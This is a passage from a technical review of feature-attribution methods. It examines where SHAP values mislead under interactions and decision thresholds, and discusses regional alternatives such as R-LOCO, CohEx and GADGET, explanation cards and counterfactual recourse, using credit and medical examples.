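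This is an extreme case of the problem that led Scornet to call importance ill-defined when features interact. Each feature's score of 0.5 reflects how often the trees split on it second, not anything it contributes by itself. If the software did not allow splits that gain nothing, the trees would never make a first split, and both features would score 0.

Permutation importance also ranks the two features equally, but the size of the scores can reveal an interaction. Shuffling either feature raises the squared error by 0.5 in the additive model and by 2 in the product model. When the features are independent and the model is perfectly accurate, the scores add up to twice the variance of the output if there are no interactions, and to more if there are. They add up to 1 in the additive model, whose output variance is 0.5, and to 4 in the product model, whose output variance is 1. An analyst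 can therefore tell that the features interact in the product model, but not which groups it treats differently.

A dependence plot for *x* shows the difference. For the additive model, all the dots at *x* = 1 lie at 0.5 and all those at *x* = −1 lie at −0.5. For the product model, each value of *x* has dots at both 0.5 and −0.5. Colouring the dots by *g* shows two crossing patterns, one rising from −0.5 to 0.5 where *g* = 1 and the other falling from 0.5 to −0.5 where *g* = −1.

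The dots move by only 1, although the output changes by 2. A formula that Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) use in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* explains why:

SHAP value of x = effect of x alone + 1/2 · effects of x with one other feature + 1/3 · effects of x with two others + …

SHAP divides each joint effect equally among the features involved, so half of the effect of *x* · *g* appears in the plot for *g*. The points in the plot also have to be coloured by the right second feature, and with 50 features, each plot has 49 candidates.

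SHAP interaction values separate a feature's main effect from its joint effects, so there is no need to search for the right second feature to colour a plot by. In the additive model, *x* has a main effect of 0.5 in size and no joint effect with *g*, while in the product model it has no main effect and its share of the joint effect is 0.5 in size. However, 50 features form 1,225 pairs, and each pair has its own value in every row. The values can also mislead when three features act together. Suppose the output is *x* · *g* · *h*, where *h* is also −1 or 1. In a row where all three features are 1, *x* has a SHAP value of 0.333, and its shares of the joint effects with *g* and *h* are 0.25 each. Its main effect must then be −0.167 for the values to add up to 0.333, although *x* alone has no effect on the expected output.

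Whether features interact also depends on the scale of the output, as Vuk, Ihlo and Behr (2026) point out in *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*. A model that multiplies a flat's area by a price per square metre contains an interaction, but the logarithm of its output is additive. SHAP can explain either a probability or its log odds, so the choice of scale can make an interaction seem larger or smaller. A rescaling that keeps the outputs in the same order can't remove a reversal, because it also keeps the direction of each effect.

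### Credit from the other side of a switch

In the product model, every feature affects every output. SHAP can also give credit to features that the model doesn't use for the person in question. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, study a model with six independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1:

f = x₁ + x₂ if x₆ ≤ 0

f = x₃ + x₄ if x₆ > 0

The sixth feature, x₆, determines which of two pairs of features the model uses, and the model never uses x₅. For a row with x₆ = −0.5, the output is x₁ + x₂.

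| Feature | Value in this row | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.2 | +0.150 |
| x₂ | 0.1 | +0.075 |
| x₃ | 0.9 | +0.225 |
| x₄ | −0.4 | −0.100 |
| x₆ | −0.5 | −0.050 |

The SHAP values add up to the correct output, 0.3, but x₃ has the largest value even though changing x₃ alone would not change the output. x₃ gets this credit from the orders in which it is added before x₆. In those orders, the switch is still equally likely to be on either side when x₃ is added, so learning that x₃ = 0.9 raises the expected output by 0.45. This happens in half of the orders, which gives x₃ a SHAP value of 0.225. Adding x₆ then shows that x₃ doesn't matter here, and the resulting drop in expected output is assigned to x₆.

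Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version for models that divide the data into box-shaped regions and use a different linear formula in each. When the features are independent, a SHAP value is a sum of contributions from all of these formulas, including those for regions that don't contain the row. A feature can therefore have a nonzero SHAP value even if its weight is zero in the row's own region and it isn't used to define the regions. Neither correlated features nor sampling error causes this, because the theorem assumes that both are absent.

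SHAP by design compares each case with the whole population, in which a high x₃ makes a high output more likely. This defense of SHAP, which also applies to the alarm, is correct, but it is little help to someone who wants to know which features the model used in her case.

An analyst can answer her question with SHAP by using only rows with x₆ ≤ 0 as background data. The values are then 0.2 for x₁, 0.1 for x₂ and 0 for everything else, including the switch, since every row in the comparison is on the same side of it. But she has to know already that x₆ is the switch and that it changes at zero.

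### Grouping rows by the features they need

Amoukou and Brunel's method, R-LOCO, searches for such regions automatically. It trains one model with all the features and, for each feature, another model without it. For every row, it scores each feature by how much worse the prediction becomes when that feature is missing. It then clusters rows with similar scores and gives every row its cluster's average scores. A new row joins the cluster whose members are closest to it.

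In the switch model, with squared error, the average scores are 1/3 each for x₁, x₂ and x₆ on one side, and 1/3 each for x₃, x₄ and x₆ on the other. All other scores are zero. Averaged over the whole dataset, the scores are 1/6 each for x₁ to x₄ and 1/3 for x₆, so they don't show that the model uses the first four features in pairs.

Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on this model and two harder ones. For each row, they counted how many of the features in use each method ranked at the top, leaving out the switches.

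| Method | Linear formulas, one switch | Curved formulas, one switch | Products, two switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO with clusters of similar feature values | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| One set of scores for the whole dataset | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |

The 41% for SHAP is hard to reconcile with the theorem. On either side of the switch, a feature's SHAP value is three quarters of the feature's own value if the feature is in use and one quarter if it isn't. With exact SHAP values, the two features in use should then take about 80% of the top two places. So SHAP does credit the wrong features in this model, but probably much less often than the table suggests.

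R-LOCO's results depend mainly on the clusters. When it was given the true regions, it was almost perfect even on the hardest model, where it otherwise got a third of the features wrong.

R-LOCO also fails on the product model. Removing either *x* or *g* reduces accuracy by the same amount in every row, so all the rows have identical records and can't be separated into clusters. Amoukou and Brunel acknowledge this problem for a similar model, x₂ multiplied by the sign of x₁, and suggest adding the direction of each change in the prediction to the record. In the product model, this would separate high outputs from low ones, but not *g* = 1 from *g* = −1. For example, the rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to different groups but would still have the same record, because both have an output of 1.

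On two real datasets, Amoukou and Brunel set the features that each method ranked highest to zero and measured how much the model's error grew. R-LOCO did best on a diabetes dataset. On Californian house prices, it did best for the top three features, but another regional method was slightly better beyond that. The test suits R-LOCO because R-LOCO also scores features by prediction error. R-LOCO describes newly trained models, which may use the features differently from the original, but this lets someone without access to the original model run it on a table of inputs and outputs.

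### Three groups of patients

*CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a medical example to show what a reader gains from scores for groups. A small decision tree predicts a disease from a patient's age and the share of relatives who have had it. The paper measures a feature's importance for a patient by the smallest change in that feature that would alter the prediction, so a smaller change means greater importance.

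By this measure, age is generally more important than family history. But the patients fall into three groups:

- For young patients with many affected relatives, both features matter.
- For middle-aged patients, and young patients with few affected relatives, only age matters.
- For older patients, neither feature matters much.

The groups follow the decision boundary, whose slope varies across the data. A global score averages these differences away. A chart of all the patients' local scores shows that importance varies, but not which patients belong to the same group.

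Calculating SHAP values as usual and then averaging their sizes within each group doesn't properly show how the model treats that group, because each value still depends on background rows from outside it. In the product model, the output for people with *g* = 1 is *x*, so *x* should get all the credit. Yet their mean absolute SHAP values are 0.5 for both *x* and *g*, the same as in the chart for everyone.

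These scores change if someone alters the model only for people outside the group. The next table shows the mean absolute SHAP values for people with *g* = 1, for whom the model outputs *x* in all three cases.

| Output for people with g = −1 | Score of x for people with g = 1 | Score of g for people with g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −x | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| x | 1 | 0 |

If the background contains only people with *g* = 1, the scores are 1 and 0 in every case. Meng and colleagues build this correction into their method, CohEx. It starts with random groups and computes each row's explanation from the rows in its group. It then redraws the groups so that their members have similar features and similar explanations. The new groups need new explanations, so the method repeats these steps until the groups stop improving. It then starts again from other random groups and keeps the best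 result.

To test how much a model's behaviour outside a group affects the group's scores, they randomly replaced some of the model's outputs outside the group and measured how much the group's explanation changed. They also ran each method several times and compared the resulting groups, using a measure that is 100% for identical groups and about 0% for unrelated ones. The table shows the results for a model of hourly bicycle rentals, with SHAP as the local method and about four groups.

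| Method | Change caused by outside behaviour | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| CohEx | 0.50 | 44% |
| Same type of clustering, without recomputing SHAP values | 3.19 | 39% |
| Clusters based on SHAP values alone | 3.60 | 80% |
| Tree of splits on the features | 2.53 | 100% |

CohEx describes a given group far more faithfully than the other methods, and its scores for a group changed much less when a random row was added. However, another run may well produce different groups. An analyst could combine the strengths of two methods by using a tree to define the groups and then recomputing SHAP values inside each one.

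In the patient example, CohEx was the only method that found a region where family history matters more than age. That test used LIME, so it shows the value of recomputing local explanations in general, not SHAP values in particular.

### Splitting the data where effects differ

The tree in this comparison was adapted from REPID, which Herbinger and two colleagues introduced in 2022. REPID handles one feature at a time. For each row, it draws a curve of the model's output as that feature varies and the others stay fixed. It then splits the data on the other features, choosing the split that makes the curves within each part most alike. Herbinger and colleagues' later method, GADGET, does this for several features at once. It also works with SHAP values and accumulated local effects (ALE), a method that adds up the model's responses to small changes in a feature near real rows.

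For each feature and each part of the data, GADGET computes

heterogeneity = Σ (effect for one row − average effect in this part)²

at various values of the feature, and picks the split that lowers the total most. With SHAP, the "effect" is the SHAP value and the average is a smooth curve through the dots of a dependence plot. GADGET therefore searches for the split that the analyst was looking for by colouring the dots. In the product model, a split on *g* turns the crossing patterns for *x* into two clean lines.

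One GADGET simulation closely resembles the product model. The effect of x₁ is 3x₁ when x₃ is positive and −3x₁ when it isn't, and x₃ also has a small effect of its own. A neural network learned this well and explained 94% of the variance in new data, but the average curve for x₁ was almost flat. GADGET split the data once, at x₃ = −0.003, which removed about 99% of the heterogeneity.

The choice of local effect matters more in harder cases. Herbinger and colleagues ran GADGET 30 times on a relationship with five regions, in which the effect of x₁ depended on up to three other features. When they computed SHAP values only once, GADGET usually stopped after one split, leaving two regions. For a boosted model, it made the next splits in only 10% of the runs. When they recomputed the SHAP values after each split, this rose to 87%, and GADGET typically found all five regions. The difference follows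 from the formula with the fractions 1/2 and 1/3, by which SHAP gives less weight to effects that involve more features. Inside a region where one of these features hardly varies, an effect of three features becomes an effect of two, so recomputed SHAP values give it more weight.

Recomputing doesn't help if no single split is useful. For the output *x* · *g* · *h*, the effect of *x* is just as varied among people with *g* = 1 as in the whole dataset, because it still depends on *h*. A method that looks only one split ahead therefore has no basis for splitting on *g* first.

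Strong correlation between features makes the splits less reliable. When x₁ and x₃ had a correlation of 0.9, GADGET chose the wrong feature for its first split for the neural network in 30% of the runs with ordinary output curves and in one of the 30 runs with SHAP. It always chose correctly with ALE, which stays closer to feature combinations that occur in the data. With correlations up to 0.7, all three versions chose correctly every time.

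GADGET can also split on features that don't interact with anything, especially in small samples. Herbinger and colleagues therefore propose first retraining the model many times on shuffled outcomes, and keeping a feature only if its effect varies more in the original model than in almost all of the retrained ones. In a simulation where x₁ and x₂ interacted and x₃ was nearly a copy of x₂, GADGET split only on x₁ and x₂ after this check, but without it also split on x₃ and sometimes on an unrelated fourth feature.

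The resulting groups are easy to describe. For a forest that predicted bicycle rentals, a single split between working days and other days removed 88% of the heterogeneity in the two features examined. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and around the middle of the day at other times, but the average curve for the hour hides this difference. The spam filter, which had 57 features, was harder to divide. After two rounds of filtering, GADGET used 12 of the features to form five regions, and a third of the heterogeneity remained.

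Herbinger and colleagues also applied GADGET to a question of fairness. They trained a model to imitate the categories of COMPAS, a commercial program that rates how likely defendants are to commit another crime. On average, their model gave African-American defendants only slightly higher risks than white defendants. GADGET split 3,373 defendants at an age of about 32 and then by their number of previous crimes, which removed 86% of the heterogeneity. The differences by ethnicity and gender were especially large among older defendants with more previous crimes and younger defendants with fewer. The average effect of ethnicity therefore understated its effect in both of these subgroups. COMPAS itself may behave differently from the imitation.

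### Clusters of local scores

Another approach is to calculate SHAP values once and cluster the rows by them, in the hope of finding people who received similar predictions for similar reasons. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, tested this on data they generated so that rows could belong to the same class in two ways. The data had 1,500 rows, ten features and three classes. Rows mostly belong to class 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both positive, to class 2 if both are negative, and to class 3 if they have opposite signs. Class 3 therefore contains one group with a positive x₁ and another with a positive x₂.

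The raw data showed no clusters when plotted in two dimensions. A decision tree, a boosted model and a neural network trained on the data classified 89%, 94% and 96% of new rows correctly. For all three, a plot of the SHAP values had four main clusters, one for class 1, one for class 2 and two for class 3. The tree's plot also had many tiny clusters, because all the rows in a leaf get the same prediction. The bar charts of mean absolute SHAP values showed only that x₁ and x₂ mattered most.

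The groups were thus present in the individual SHAP values but disappeared when the chart averaged those values. An analyst who keeps the individual values can recover much of what a global chart hides. Lin and Fukuyama show this recovery in plots but don't quantify it, and they warn that the plotting method can create false clusters.

The groups in this example are also easy to find because the score for class 1 includes the separate terms 4x₁ and 4x₂ as well as the product term 4x₁x₂. For a model that has learned these terms exactly, a row with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −3 has SHAP values of −6 for x₁ and −30 for x₂. A row on the other route, with x₁ = −3 and x₂ = 3, has values of −30 and −6. Without the separate terms, both features would get −18 on both routes, and no clustering of the SHAP values could tell the groups apart.

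The product model has no separate terms, so clustering its SHAP values fails in this way. The rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have SHAP values of 0.5 for each feature, so they fall into the same cluster despite their different values of *g*. To find the groups, a method has to compare SHAP values with feature values, as GADGET and a coloured dependence plot do.

This may partly explain why Amoukou and Brunel found clusters of SHAP values no better than ordinary SHAP on the diabetes data. They conclude that SHAP values contain too little information to identify regions. Lin and Fukuyama's result shows that this conclusion is too general, since whether SHAP values can identify regions depends on whether the groups get their predictions from different features or from the same features in different directions.

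Another option is to cluster a different kind of local score. *Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) adapts impurity importance to single rows. A decision tree makes the same predictions as a linear regression with one term for each split, and a feature's impurity importance is proportional to the share of variance that its terms account for. *Local MDI+* adds each feature itself as a further term and refits the regression with a penalty on large weights, using out-of-bag rows as well as training rows. A feature's score for a row is the part of the refitted prediction that comes from the feature's terms.

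Local MDI+ was tested against three other methods on 12 datasets by keeping only the 10% of features each method ranked highest in each training row, replacing the others with their averages and training a new forest. With 1 as the best rank, local MDI+ averaged 1.3, LIME 2.3 and TreeSHAP 3.1. The top features from local MDI+ also changed least when the forest was retrained with other random seeds.

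One study clustered homes in Miami by their local feature-importance scores and fitted a separate linear regression for sale price in each cluster. With clusters based on local MDI+, the error was about 40% lower than with one regression for all the homes. Clusters based on SHAP values or LIME reduced the error by less. The comparison between clusterings is more informative, because several regressions will often fit better than one however the homes are grouped. Most of the improvement came with the first four clusters, which correspond to homes near the city centre, large homes in wealthy suburbs, and smaller and larger homes in the outer suburbs.

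These tests reward scores that identify features related to the true outcome. Local MDI+ refits the trees' regressions to the outcomes, so it describes a corrected version of the forest rather than the one that made the prediction. Loecher's shrunken SHAP values have the same drawback. Local MDI+ wouldn't separate the groups in the product model either, because averaging over trees again gives each feature about half of every output.

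Vuk and colleagues find the groups directly from the forest. For a given person, their method lists combinations of features with directions, such as "high x₁ and low x₂", that appear often both in the whole forest and on that person's paths through the trees. A doctor could read such a list more easily than a table of interaction values. However, the method ignores splits that barely reduce the impurity. The first split in the product model is one of these, so the method would record only the feature in the second split and miss the pair.

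A cluster is only a list of rows, so interpreting it takes a further step. Lin and Fukuyama compared the average feature values in each cluster and found that their two groups in class 3 had opposite signs for x₁ and x₂. Amoukou and Brunel trained a small decision tree to predict each row's cluster. For R-LOCO's clusters in the switch model, the tree split first on x₆ at zero, which is the true boundary. For clusters of rows with similar feature values, it split first on x₅, the one feature the model never uses.

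## What the scores say about a decision and how to change it

SHAP values explain how a score differs from the average score, but a lender's decision depends on whether the score reaches a threshold. Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 1, with higher scores for safer borrowers. The average score is 0.40, approval requires at least 0.60, and one applicant scores 0.55. Her SHAP values add up to +0.15 because her score is above average, but the lender refuses her because it is below 0.60.

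### Explaining the score and explaining the decision

Suppose the score is a sum of points for three features, so that each SHAP value is the applicant's points minus the average points.

| Feature | Her points | Average points | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.30 | 0.15 | +0.15 |
| Savings | 0.15 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| Repayment record | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.40 | +0.15 |

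Income has the largest SHAP value, but it cannot be the reason for the refusal, because it raised her score. Her repayment record has one of the smallest values, yet an average record would have raised her score to exactly 0.60. The SHAP values would be the same if the threshold were 0.50 and the lender had approved her.

With interactions, even a feature that raised the score a great deal can be irrelevant to the decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give an example with three yes-or-no features, all equal to 1, and the score

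A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

The decision is yes if the score is at least 1. With a row of zeros as the baseline, the SHAP values for A₁, A₂ and A₃ are 6, 6 and 10, so A₃ ranks first. But A₃ never affects the decision. Whatever A₃ is, the score is at least 1 if A₁ or A₂ is 1, and 0 if both are 0.

An analyst can instead apply SHAP to the decision itself, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The values for A₁, A₂ and A₃ are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the 0 for A₃ is correct. However, a model with the score A₁A₂ has the same three values. Under that model, changing either A₁ or A₂ to 0 reverses the decision, while under the original model both have to change. An applicant therefore can't learn from the values whether one change would be enough.

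### Comparing with approved applicants

The usual fix is to compare a refused applicant with people the model approves. Kumar and colleagues point out that people usually want this kind of contrast from an explanation. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) picks a reference point among the approved cases and divides the difference between the applicant's prediction and the reference point's prediction among the features.

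Suppose applicants who just passed have an average score of 0.62, with 0.22 points for income, 0.20 for savings and 0.20 for repayment record. Compared with this group, the refused applicant's SHAP values are +0.08 for income, −0.05 for savings and −0.10 for repayment record, which add up to −0.07. Her repayment record now accounts for most of the shortfall. The SHAP value for her savings has changed sign because her savings are above the average for all applicants but below the average for those who just passed.

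In *Do not explain without context* (2021), a customer's SHAP values for wages and savings also depend on whether the customer is compared with everyone or with people who paid off their credit. The paper recommends the second comparison for a customer who asks how to get credit. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) compares an applicant called Ruth with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. She asked for a larger loan than they had on average, but this slightly improved her chances. Her loan would have lasted about twice as long as theirs, which lowered her chances considerably. If a shorter loan doesn't suit her, she can repeat the comparison with successful applicants who had longer loans.

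*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) favours comparing an applicant with people who score close to the threshold, because this shows where she fell short of qualifying. Comparing her with people who score 0.90 would mostly show differences she doesn't need to close to qualify.

Even when applicants are compared only with people near the threshold, the choice of those people can change the main reason for a refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated a lender that refuses the riskiest 20% of applicants. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. Switching from random to similar people changed the main reason for 32% of the refused applicants.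 Errors in the model mattered much less, as the main reason was the same under the trained model and the true risk rule 93% of the time when the comparison group was the same.

The applicant in the table had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the available credit on cards and similar accounts. Positive contributions raise the predicted risk, measured in log odds.

| | Random people who just passed | Similar people who just passed |
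|---|---|---|
| Share with an overdue account | 54% | 100% |
| Average share of available credit in use | 53% | 27% |
| Contribution of overdue accounts | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of card borrowing | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Total gap, including other features | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the change was unusually large. Both explanations are correct. The applicant was using the same share of available credit as the random group but had worse payment problems. Compared with the similar group, the applicant had much the same payment problems but was using about twice the share of available credit. Shapley's formula doesn't determine which comparison to use, so a lender should choose a rule for picking one before it sees the results.

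Even with a suitable comparison group, the top-ranked features may not be the best ones to change. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 to the log odds of default, though neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. SHAP splits the 4 equally, giving each feature 2, so a letter that lists the top two reasons would name missed payments and recent applications. But correcting either the credit history or the use of credit would remove the whole 4. If the lender had recorded her use of credit wrongly, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

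Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone can also fail. If a penalty applies when either of two features is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so both features score zero.

### Why a SHAP value does not give a direction

An applicant who wants a different decision needs to know at least whether raising a feature would raise her score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP values can be no better than guessing for this task. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear:

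- *Complete* is another word for efficiency: the features' values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
- *Linear* means that in an additive model, a feature's value is the same as it would be for its own function alone.

Marginal SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that averages the slope of the output along a path from a reference point to the row.

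Bilodeau and colleagues treat the task as a test between two hypotheses about the model near a particular row, for example that the score rises with income or that it falls. The reader sees the SHAP values and decides by any rule, which may include tossing a coin. *Specificity* is the chance of a correct answer when the score rises, and *sensitivity* is the chance of a correct answer when it falls. Both refer to the worst case among the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem says that

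specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A reader who ignores the SHAP values and tosses a coin reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. Always answering "rises" also reaches it, with 1 and 0.

A model whose only feature is income shows why. By completeness, income's SHAP value is the score minus the average score, whatever the slope. The table shows two such models for a population with four equally common incomes.

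| Income | Score, model A | Score, model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| £30,000 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| £40,000 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| £45,000 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.40 |

For an applicant who earns £40,000, income has a SHAP value of +0.15 in both model A and model B. If she earned £45,000, model A would approve her and model B would lower her score. Any rule that uses only the SHAP value would produce the same advice about raising her income for both models, and that advice would be wrong for one of them.

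The proof uses the same method for models with many features. It gives the model any desired behaviour near the row, then changes the feature's function further away until the average produces the desired SHAP value. Linearity ensures that the other features don't interfere. These models are additive, so even in an additive model a single SHAP value doesn't reveal the direction of an effect.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the row, and the background data must include some values outside that neighbourhood. Second, the set of possible models must include ones that combine the behaviour of interest near the row with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which is true of ordinary neural networks. The features don't have to be independent. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but don't prove one.

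The second assumption fails if the reader knows the model is linear. In that case, dividing a SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average gives the exact weight. The theorem also doesn't affect questions about extremely small changes, because the slope at the row answers those, although SHAP values may not. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people about actual trained models.

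Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They treated a positive SHAP value as a prediction that raising the feature would raise the output, and varied how large the value had to be to count. For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the predictions were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and the plain gradient did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on the images.

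This test is partly unfair to SHAP because, like Ragodos and colleagues' test of signs, it doesn't allow for the way a SHAP value's sign reverses when a feature is below its average. The experiments show that the usual reading of the sign is unreliable, and the theorem rules out any reading of the same values that would be reliable for every model.

### Running the model instead

Anyone with access to the model can answer the applicant's question by entering £45,000 instead of £40,000. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and calculate how many runs it takes. Suppose the model's slope is at most 1, and an auditor wants to know whether changing ten features by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. With about 20,000 runs, the auditor would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features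 that change together, but for one feature under the same conditions, five evenly spaced runs are enough.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, use direct testing to score each feature by the share of possible changes to that feature alone that would lead to approval. The analyst first lists which changes are possible. For example, age can't change at will, and the number of late payments must be a whole number.

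In one example, the model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve the same person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval and scores 1, while age scores 0. The score treats all possible changes as equally likely, so it doesn't show that finding a guarantor may be harder than paying off a loan.

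Cheon and colleagues use the phrase "reasons without recourse" for explanations that name features an applicant can't use to change the decision. For one applicant refused by a credit model, the four features with the largest SHAP values were all of this kind. Some could not change, and no possible change to the others would have led to approval. Only monthly income and having multiple credit lines could have changed the decision, and neither was among the four.

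Sometimes nothing the applicant can do would help. In another of their examples, a model approves only people who are under 60 and have savings of at least 60,000. A quarter of the people in the data meet both conditions. For someone over 60 with savings below that amount, age and savings each have a SHAP value of −0.125. A letter based on these values would list low savings as a reason for the refusal, even though no amount of saving would lead to approval. The responsiveness scores are zero for both features, which means either that the decision is fixed or that several features would have to change together.

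### A plot that rises while the risk falls

A single SHAP value gives little information about whether raising a feature would raise or lower the prediction, but an analyst can plot the values of many people. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a plot can also mislead, using the example of a hypothetical doctor whose model predicts heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, age has a SHAP value of −0.22, which lowers the predicted risk. In the dependence plot, most patients of about that age have values between −0.3 and −0.1, and the values rise to about zero by age 53. The doctor concludes that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older.

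SHAP values for age can wrongly suggest how a patient's predicted risk would change with age. Among one patient and the 50 most similar patients in the data, these values rise with age. But when Günther and colleagues changed only that patient's age and reran the model, the predicted risk fell as age increased.

This can happen because the plot shows only one part of the prediction. A model with two features is enough to produce the effect. Suppose half the patients are older, and half have angina (chest pain) during exercise, independently of age. The model predicts these risks:

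| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| No angina | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Angina | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The average risk is 0.64. For patients with angina, the SHAP values are:

| | Younger | Older | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP value of age | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| SHAP value of angina | +0.31 | +0.13 | −0.18 |
| Predicted risk | 0.90 | 0.82 | −0.08 |

For patients with angina, the SHAP value of age rises with age, but the value of angina falls by more. For patients without angina, the value of age rises from −0.23 to +0.23, so every older patient's dot in the plot for age is above every younger patient's. A doctor looking at this plot would see a clear upward trend and could not tell that the risk falls with age for patients with angina. In an additive model, angina would have the same SHAP value at any age, and the plot for age would show the whole change in the prediction.

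Few useful models are exactly additive, but the doctor needs the property only approximately, and only for patients similar to this one. Günther and colleagues therefore propose a local test. In a region *U* around the patient, feature *j* passes if

average over U of Var(SHAP value of j | value of j) ≤ ε

The variance measures the vertical scatter in the dependence plot and is zero if the dots form a single curve. If all *d* features pass, then some additive model *g* satisfies

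average over U of (f − g)² ≤ d² · ε

To obtain *g*, the analyst averages each feature's SHAP values at each value of that feature, sums these averages across the features, and adds the model's average output.

In the two-feature example, with all the patients as the region, the variance is 0.0081 for both features. The bound is 4 × 0.0081 = 0.0324, which allows a typical error of 0.18, and the additive model is wrong by that much for every patient. For patients with angina, it predicts that risk rises with age from 0.72 to 1.00, when the risk actually falls from 0.90 to 0.82.

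Conversely, Günther and colleagues prove that if a model is everywhere within ε of an additive one, the variance is at most 4ε², so a nearly additive model will pass a suitably strict test. But a small average error over a region doesn't rule out a large error for one patient.

### What an explanation card adds

Günther and colleagues propose that whoever supplies an explanation should also state on an *explanation card* which conclusions it supports. Their card for SHAP starts with the prediction and describes the region to which the rest of the card applies. In their example, the prediction is for a patient, and the region is the smallest box that contains that patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. It covers men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure between 112 and 160, and it also has limits on cholesterol, heart rate and other features.

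The card then has a plot for each feature, with the SHAP values of the patient and the neighbours as dots and a line through them that estimates the feature's effect. Two dotted lines show how far the model's behaviour can differ from this estimate. To draw them for age, the software varies only the age of each neighbour and records how the prediction changes. It shifts each resulting curve to pass through the neighbour's dot. The dotted lines mark the highest and lowest of these curves at each age.

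If the dotted lines are close together and rise with age, the predicted risk rises with age for everyone whose data went into the card. In an additive model, the lines would coincide. In the two-feature example, they are at −0.41 and +0.13 for younger patients and at −0.13 and +0.41 for older ones. A line that falls from +0.13 to −0.13 would fit between them, so the plot doesn't show whether a given patient's risk rises or falls. The card for the patient whose risk fell with age also has a wide gap between the lines, so the doctor can see that the plot shouldn't be used to judge the effect of age.

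The dots also show whether similar patients have similar SHAP values. In a forest of fully grown trees, a patient's nearest neighbours of about the same age had both positive and negative SHAP values for age. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are informative, as they defined the term in their earlier paper, if they come with a region in which the values vary little enough.

The dotted lines come from running the model on changed rows, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. A doctor who is interested in only one patient could skip the SHAP values and look at how the prediction changes with that patient's age. The card is more useful to someone who wants to know whether the same pattern holds for similar patients. Günther and colleagues haven't yet tested whether their cards help people avoid mistakes, and they acknowledge that the card for SHAP is rather technical.

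### Counterfactual explanations and their limits

A *counterfactual explanation* names a change that would reverse the decision, such as "with £3,000 more in savings, you would have received the loan". According to *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), a counterfactual is standardly defined as the closest point to the applicant's row that gets the other decision. The explanation therefore depends on the decision threshold, unlike SHAP values. Researchers call it *recourse* when its purpose is to help someone get a better decision. The closest point may be useless for recourse, because it might require a lower age or a combination of values that nobody has. Practical methods therefore allow only changes that a person could make and that lead to a realistic row.

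Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features instead of a point. Replacing the values of all the features in the set with chosen alternatives, such as the averages, changes the decision, but replacing only some of them does not. In the example with A₁, A₂ and A₃, the only such set is {A₁, A₂}. For the score A₁A₂, there are two, {A₁} and {A₂}. These sets therefore distinguish the models that had the same SHAP values. A person can also have several correct explanations. One applicant in their credit data could have obtained a loan if any one of loan amount, income or credit score had been average.

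However, a counterfactual guarantees the decision only at the exact point it specifies. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests that she increase the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn and save more and reapply in two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that her new age and income won't matter. Both assumptions are reasonable if the decision boundary is simple, but a random forest's boundary can have many small steps and pockets, so a slightly different balance or age could lead to another refusal. The person with three loans faces the same problem, since paying off one loan leads to approval but paying off two does not.

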